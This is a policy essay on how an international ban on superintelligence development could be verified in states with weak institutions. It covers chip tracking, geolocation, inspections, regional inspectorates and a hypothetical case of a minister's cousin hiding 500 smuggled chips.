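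Aila Matanock's *Governance Delegation Agreements* (2014) studies treaties that give outsiders legal authority inside a state for a fixed time. She argues that they succeed at simple tasks, but at complex ones only under certain conditions. Domestic ratification also gives them a legitimacy that an imposed mission lacks. In the Solomon Islands, for example, parliament approved an Australian-led mission in 2003, and within months foreign police and soldiers had collected thousands of guns from militias and the public. Counting chips at declared sites would be a simple task, but judging whether a laboratory's research is forbidden would be a complex one.

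A host government's legal consent can also fail. Australia sent police to Papua New Guinea in 2004 under an agreement that protected them from local prosecution. The country's Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that this immunity was unconstitutional, and Australia withdrew them. Chip inspectors would need similar immunity, because otherwise a minister could have an inspector arrested for causing trouble. Each country's courts would have to settle whether its constitution allows such immunity before the inspectors arrived.

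In *Sovereignty Sharing in Fragile States* (2021), John Ciorciari is more cautious than Krasner about what these contracts achieve, because outsiders still need local partners who want the same things. For example, the court that tried Khmer Rouge leaders in Cambodia had Cambodian and foreign judges, and decisions required votes from both. The government accepted trials of a few aged leaders but opposed cases against others, which Cambodian judges blocked. The court convicted three people in 16 years and cost more than $300 million.

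Consent is also less free when a country is penalised for refusing. Under MIRI's draft, a poor country that refused inspectors could not buy AI chips, and the United States and China would write rules that it could not veto. Those two countries would also have to accept monitoring, which is more equal than most shared sovereignty has been. But either could block an inspection on its own territory, which Liberia or Guatemala could not do. Poor countries might find the arrangement easier to accept if some of the inspectors visiting American and Chinese data centres came from Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia.

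## What could verify a ban where institutions are weak

Inspectors, whether local or foreign, need something they can count and a government that would be worse off if it hid it. The cases so far differ widely on both points.

| Case | Suppliers or firms to watch | Visibility | Who detects breaches | Who pays | What failure costs the state | Do rulers gain by cheating? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
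| AI chips in Southeast Asia | One dominant seller | Low once indoors | Customs, US investigators, informants | Each government | Investment and, since November 2026, chips | Yes, through investment | Large-scale smuggling |
| Bank supervision | Dozens of banks per country | Low | National supervisor | The state | Little until banks fail | Often | Good rules, weak use |
| Money-laundering rules | Many banks and agents | Very low | Foreign evaluators | The state | Slower payments, less foreign money | Sometimes | Laws nearly everywhere, results in few places |
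| Nuclear safeguards | Few | High for declared material | IAEA | IAEA members and the state | Nuclear trade, sanctions | Rarely | Mostly kept; Iraq and Syria hid programmes |
| North Korea sanctions | One source | Mixed | UN panel, then 11 governments | The state | Bad publicity | A little | Patchy; largest breaches in China and Russia |
| Ship registries | Many flags | High | Analysts, foreign navies | Shipowners | Foreign pressure | A little, through fees | Tankers changed flags |
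| Ozone treaty | Few large producers | Gas measurable in the air | Customs, air stations | Rich members | Trade in the chemicals | Hardly | Near-complete phase-out; one large breach |
| Hired customs inspectors | Many importers | Medium | Foreign companies | Importing government | Revenue | Only if they share bribes | More revenue; some smuggling moved |
| Gujarat audits | Hundreds of factories | Medium | Private auditors | A common fund | Little | Hardly | Honest reports, less pollution |
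| CICIG in Guatemala | Criminal networks | Low | UN-backed investigators | Donors | Little | Yes | Convictions, then expulsion |
| Syria's chemical weapons | The state itself | Low if hidden | OPCW | Mostly foreign governments | Air strikes | Yes | Declared stock gone, some hidden |

The ozone treaty did best, but it had almost every advantage, so the table cannot show which one mattered most. The episodes are also well-documented ones, not a random sample. Still, the results track how much rulers stood to gain by cheating more closely than anything else in the table. Even very weak governments mostly kept their commitments when their rulers had little to gain by cheating, but neither good rules nor capable outsiders helped for long when rulers had a lot to gain.

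Having few suppliers helps enforce a ban only if those suppliers or their governments want it to work. A handful of companies made most CFCs, and the big producers stopped selling them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, yet smugglers still took hundreds of thousands of them to China, and Nvidia kept selling in Southeast Asia until American law made it risky.

The cases conflict most on whether punishment works. The threat of a blacklist pushed reluctant parliaments to pass anti-money-laundering laws, but many of the agents who set up shell companies ignored the rules. The threat worked best on places like the Cayman Islands, which had a lot to lose and had officials able to act. Foreign funding also has a mixed record. It worked when it paid for a narrow task that someone could check, such as licensing imports or auditing a factory, but it didn't stop newcomers from opening illegal CFC plants.

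Supporters of a ban often cite the ozone treaty as a precedent. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on MIRI's draft, Scher (2025) uses such precedents only to show that a ban is not unthinkable. He estimates that the CFC market was worth around $10 billion when governments signed the treaty and guesses that the AI industry is some thirty times larger.

### Tools that work from outside the country

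Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into three jobs: keeping new chips inside the monitoring system, finding hidden chips, and making sure monitored chips aren't used for anything forbidden. They compared eight proposals and found that these mostly address monitored chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as smaller clusters become dangerous. This is a problem for weak states because that search depends more on local police than the other two jobs do.

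| Tool | What the host state must do | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking from the factory | Almost nothing until chips arrive | Possible now | Misses chips already sold |
| Satellites | Nothing | In use | Miss smaller sites |
| Power records | Share electricity data | Usable now | Other businesses look similar |
| Chips that report their location | Little | Prototype | Chips must be online |
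| Chips with limited use | Admit installers and inspectors | Simple versions soon, secure ones in years | Tampering |
| Inspectors on site | Give safe, prompt access | Usable now | Labour, staged visits |
| Re-running declared work | Admit equipment, share records | Needs research | Covers only known chips |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Let people talk, or leave | Usable now | Depends on loyalty |

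Tracking new chips requires the least from a weak state. Scher guesses that about three factories in the world make nearly all the main processors for AI chips, so monitors could record everything that leaves those factories. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Tracking still works as smaller clusters become dangerous, because monitors follow each chip individually.

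But it comes too late for the chips already sold. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips and could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite this count, think investigators could trace much of the rest. That would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for, enough for 2,000 clusters of 500.

Satellites can look for those clusters without anyone's permission, but only the big ones stand out. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on a 2,000-square-metre building. At 1,000 chips, ordinary air-cooled chillers are enough, and hospitals and supermarkets have those too. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with air conditioning like that on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings. An image-recognition program that Koopmanschap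 and Barten describe found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better. Aircraft take sharper pictures, but a government can refuse to let them fly over.

Electricity records can reveal a data centre because it uses nearly the same amount of power day and night, but cold stores, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines do too. Koopmanschap and Barten count millions of electricity customers worldwide whose demand resembles that of 100 chips. A small poor country would have far fewer such customers, and an inspector might be able to visit them all if the power company hands over its records.

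A chip can also help to reveal where it is. A server at a known place sends it a message, the chip signs the reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

A reply within 4 milliseconds puts the chip at most 400 kilometres away. Slowing the reply only makes the chip look more distant. However, estimates have to allow for ordinary, slower connections, so a smuggler with a fast private cable could make the chip look closer than it is. Someone who extracted the secret key could fake the location.

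Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, report that researchers have already tried a basic version of this method on H100s, and that Nvidia is developing its own. They cite estimates of under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. That is cheap, and a server in a neighbouring country might be enough. But the method can't locate a chip that is in a crate or kept offline by its owner. It would help to show that chips had left Malaysia, but it is too imprecise to show that they had moved from one building to another within Kuala Lumpur.

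An American bill, the Chip Security Act, would require some form of location check on exported chips. In March 2026 the semiconductor industry's trade group called the bill's demands "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports a congressman's account that Nvidia, a member of that group, told him privately it could provide such checks. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment. By November the bill had still not been added to the annual defence act.

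### Tools that need someone inside

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable today, though labour-intensive, and notes that the most demanding audits, designed to catch active deception, are not yet feasible. In the Super Micro case, according to the indictment, smugglers filled a site with dummy servers carrying copied labels and serial numbers, and one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to check people's credentials and test whether the machines run.

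Where roads are dangerous or inspectors are scarce, staff could walk through the site with a camera while an inspector abroad tells them which rack to open. This is cheaper than a visit but easier to fake. Because AI can now generate convincing live video, the inspector might ask staff to hold up a code she has just invented.

Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to send in particular chips, chosen at random by serial number, within 24 to 48 hours. The owner would deliver them to an embassy, for example. If an owner has sold a share *f* of its chips and inspectors ask for *k* of them, then

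chance of asking for a missing chip = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

If a tenth of the chips were missing, 20 requests would have an 88 per cent chance of revealing the loss, and 44 would have a 99 per cent chance. The host government would need to do little more than let the parcels through. But someone must already have a list of serial numbers and owners, and embassy staff would have to recognise a fake chip.

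It is harder to find out what a chip has been computing. One approach is to make chips poorly suited to forbidden training. Training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished one, so inspectors could connect chips in small groups, with fast cables within groups and slow ones between them. Scher and Thiergart consider this feasible with minor changes to existing technology, and a weak state's officials could help to check the cables. Their example of 128 chips per group is too large for MIRI's limit, since 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP on their own in 91 days. The groups would have to be much smaller, and better methods of training across slow connections would make the approach less effective.

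More ambitious designs attach a tamper-proof processor to each chip to check or restrict what the chip does. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on such mechanisms and expected robust ones to take another two to five years.

A verifier can check a data centre's declared work by re-running a random sample of its jobs on a separate computer that both sides trust. The data centre has to record every job. If the results match and the recorded jobs account for nearly all the chips' time, the owner could not have fitted in a forbidden run. Two thousand H100s provide 730,000 chip-days a year, and on MIRI's assumptions a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 11,700 of them, or 1.6 per cent. To rule out such a run, the owner would have to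 account for more than 98 per cent of the chips' time.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a cluster. The owner must later match this fingerprint to the cluster's declared jobs. This avoids having to trust the chips, but the paper leaves undeclared computers outside its scope, so even a perfect version would not help with a cluster that nobody had found.

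People who know about such a cluster can reveal it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on technology that still needs a lot of research, and the others are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes close to ready but of uncertain effect, because success depends largely on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. MIRI's draft would offer informants anonymous channels and asylum for their families. Asylum matters most where courts wouldn't protect them.

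Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. This suits a weak state that is willing to grant that access, since foreigners can then do most of the technical work.

### A minister's relative and 500 chips

Suppose a small, poor country called Carania has joined the ban. It has a few dozen customs officers and one declared data centre with 2,000 H100-equivalents, which serves banks, hospitals and a university. The interior minister's cousin has another 500 in a warehouse outside the capital, which he smuggled in before the treaty and has not declared. They would have cost about $16 million new. Under MIRI's assumptions, they could reach the draft's limit for a training run in 23 days.

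MIRI's staged timetable gives authorities until day 100 to find a cluster of this size, and the cousin could have finished four forbidden runs by then.

The cousin's warehouse is hard to identify from outside. His chips draw between 0.5 and 1.2 megawatts, and the building might pass for a cold store in a satellite picture. Even the declared data centre, at 2 to 5 megawatts, is below the size that satellites reliably find, and foreigners know about that one because Carania told them. The cousin keeps his chips offline, so they report no location. The manufacturer's records show that they went to a dealer in another country. If anyone counts the dealer's stock, the shortfall of 500 chips will be in that country's register, not Carania's.

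Customs in Carania let the crates through because the papers described electrical components and nobody on duty could recognise a server. Training and an outside inspection company might have prevented that. The state power company then noticed a new customer with unusually steady demand, and a clerk reported it to the interior ministry, which did nothing. More training would not have helped there, because the ministry had been captured.

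If an electrician tells someone about the warehouse, a neighbouring government can ask for a challenge inspection. If Washington and Beijing agree, Carania has 24 hours to open the building. The chips fill about 63 servers, which would fit in one or two lorries, so Carania could move them before the inspectors arrived. Foreign officials would have to be nearby already to search the lorries. The inspectors might find an empty building with a lot of cooling equipment, which would be suspicious but would not show where the chips had gone.

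Each of the possible substitutes for a capable state would change this story at a different point.

**Refusing chips to uncertified states.** Belfield would build his scheme of certified importers in stages, starting with a registry of unique chip numbers, then adding records of each transfer and random audits, and later security features on the chips. Carania could easily get a certificate that depended on having the right laws. One that depended on accurate counts would be harder to get, but the agency might still certify Carania because smuggled chips would not appear in its import figures. The rule would be more useful after someone found the cluster, because the declared data centre will need replacement chips within a few years, and its owner and customers would press the government to regain the certificate. Belfield warns that such institutions may take years or decades to build.

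**Moving chips abroad.** Carania could send its 2,000 declared chips to a monitored site in another country and use them remotely. Any large AI cluster in Carania would then be illegal, and smugglers could no longer pass off servers as spare parts for the legal data centre. This would make an honest officer's job much easier, but it would not reveal the cousin's warehouse.

Carania would also depend on its host. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists the risks to the United States of putting its own data centres abroad: the host's laws apply there, the host gains leverage in a dispute, and the buildings may come under attack. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East. Carania has more reason to worry than the United States, since it could do less about a host that cut off its hospitals.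 It could reduce the risk by splitting its chips between two hosts that are unlikely to act together.

**A regional inspectorate** comes closest to fixing what failed in Carania. Inspectors employed by ten neighbouring countries could read the power company's records themselves, and the minister could not transfer them. But Carania would have had to give them the right to see those records and enter buildings without the ministry's consent. A government would agree to that much more readily before anyone close to it owned a cluster.

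A fund could pay for customs training and a chip register. It could also offer informants 1 per cent of a hidden cluster's price, about $160,000 in this case, which might persuade an electrician to risk his job by reporting it. Scher and colleagues note that governments may object to foreigners paying their citizens to inform. Buying the cousin's chips might also work, if he only wants money and cannot easily replace them.

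Lenders and cloud companies could penalise a country on a list of unreliable hosts by refusing to deal with it. That would hurt the legal data centre long before it hurt the cousin, who has already paid for his chips and doesn't need a foreign loan. The data centre's owner might then report the cousin's warehouse to the authorities, if he knows about it.

The best combination is probably a reward, regional inspectors who can act on a tip, and an automatic halt to chip deliveries if the government obstructs the inspectors. This combination would probably find the cluster eventually, but there is no evidence here that it would do so within 23 days. The most reliable protection would have been a stricter count of the dealer's stock abroad, before the chips reached Carania.

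### Small clusters, ideas and determined rulers

Some of what a ban needs from a capable state, such as finding small clusters, has no good substitute. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that even a carefully concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents would stay hidden. Scher says in his talk that finding smaller data centres is much harder and that it is unclear whether it will work. His confidence rests partly on companies mostly obeying the law and on staff reporting those that don't, which is less likely where courts are weak and jobs are scarce.

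If factory tracking worked, hidden chips would wear out and nobody could replace them, so the first few years would be the most dangerous. But Scher and Thiergart expect progress in training one model across many sites, which would let several small clusters do the work of a large one. Koopmanschap and Barten leave ordinary gaming chips out of their analysis. If those became good enough for dangerous training, a chip register would no longer be enough, even in countries with strong institutions.

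The ban on research is even harder to verify, because someone can work out a better training method with a few colleagues and ordinary computers, with no shipment to intercept. Scher calls verifying this part one of the weak points of the plan. The interviews, auditors and checks on where people work in MIRI's draft might cover a country with twenty such researchers if they stayed where they were, but an experienced researcher who arrived on a tourist visa would be easy to miss.

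For poor countries, paying AI researchers to do other work may be a better option than policing them. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center as a precedent. From 1994 it gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills. AI researchers would cost more because companies pay the best of them enormous salaries, but those salaries should fall if governments really forbid AI development.

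No safeguard inside a country can replace its ruler's consent. If Carania's president wanted the 500 chips himself, he could close the regional office and arrest the electrician. Other governments would then have to rely on spies, defectors, the threat to withhold chips and, under MIRI's draft, sabotage or air strikes. But the ruler of a weak state is unlikely to make his own chips, so he would have to use those he had or smuggle more. If he had a powerful ally, as Assad had in Russia, other governments might be unable to agree on an inspection.

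### An order run by two governments

Poor countries would have good reasons to call a treaty unfair even if it worked technically. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would control the rules and the approvals, and they would also receive all the information the Technical Body collects, unfiltered. Militarily sensitive sites may get lighter physical inspection, and most of the large ones would presumably belong to the great powers. Scher and colleagues admit that this could damage the agreement if other countries see it as unfair.

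They reply that power over AI already lies with the United States and China, that the treaty centralises only what it must, and that other states could join the Council. Another reply is based on a comparison with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five states keep their nuclear weapons while the rest gave up the option. Under the AI ban, the United States and China would stop building superintelligence too, and would lose more by it than anyone else. That makes the duties fairer than those in the nuclear treaty, but control over them would be no more equal.

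Neither the United States nor China is close to offering even this. Chatham House, a London think tank, judges that the United States has no incentive to bind its AI industry by treaty and that China cannot accept outside access to its companies' models and training.

Poor countries also fear losing computing power before they have much of it. Chatham House finds that many governments in the Global South put access to chips, data and infrastructure ahead of writing their own rules. Supporters of the ban answer that a country could keep running existing models, and that the draft encourages AI for medicine, climate science and other specific uses. This is a good answer for a clinic that wants a translation tool.

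A university that wants to train a model in a local language would fare worse, because any training run of more than about a week on sixteen H100s would need American and Chinese approval. The draft lets the Technical Body exempt safe kinds of work, and a standing exemption for such models would remove much of the burden. The research ban also covers more efficient chips and more efficient ways of training general models. Greater efficiency would make AI cheap enough for poor countries, so they would give up a real benefit even if they never wanted superintelligence.

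The powers needed to enforce a ban are dangerous. An agency that can enter buildings, read electricity bills and question scientists could use those powers against journalists. Scher and colleagues concede that the draft's central facilities and tracking of researchers could serve an authoritarian government. Their main reply is that superintelligence would be worse, because it might give one to ten people control over the most powerful technology in history. They also suggest narrow legal powers, more openness and shared control by several countries.

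The reply is strong if one accepts their view of superintelligence, but it doesn't help a journalist in Carania. Baker and colleagues offer more specific protections. They say monitoring should reveal as little confidential data as possible, several parties should have to approve any enforcement action, and the system should cover only large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of chips running for months. MIRI's threshold of 16 chips removes most of that last protection. A weak state might therefore do better to let its own officials count chips and keep records, and to leave searches and interviews to outsiders who have no stake in its domestic politics.

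States that refuse to join would face the most pressure. The coalition would withhold AI chips from them and control their purchases of all other chips made with 28-nanometre or newer technology, including the processors in phones and laptops. It could also bar them from renting AI computing or using AI services. Parties to the ban could attack a data centre in a country that had never accepted it.

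Supporters argue that one superintelligence anywhere would endanger everyone, including people in the country that built it, so no state has a right to take the risk. They expect nearly all governments to join willingly once they understand the danger. The draft also treats force as a last resort, forbids annexation and regime change, and requires a public explanation of each attack. But the Executive Council would judge afterwards whether an attack was justified, and either of its founding members, the United States and China, could block a finding against itself. These are also the two countries most likely to have carried out the attack. An independent court or a panel from countries without large AI industries would be a better judge, though both countries have always been reluctant to let such a body rule on their use of force.
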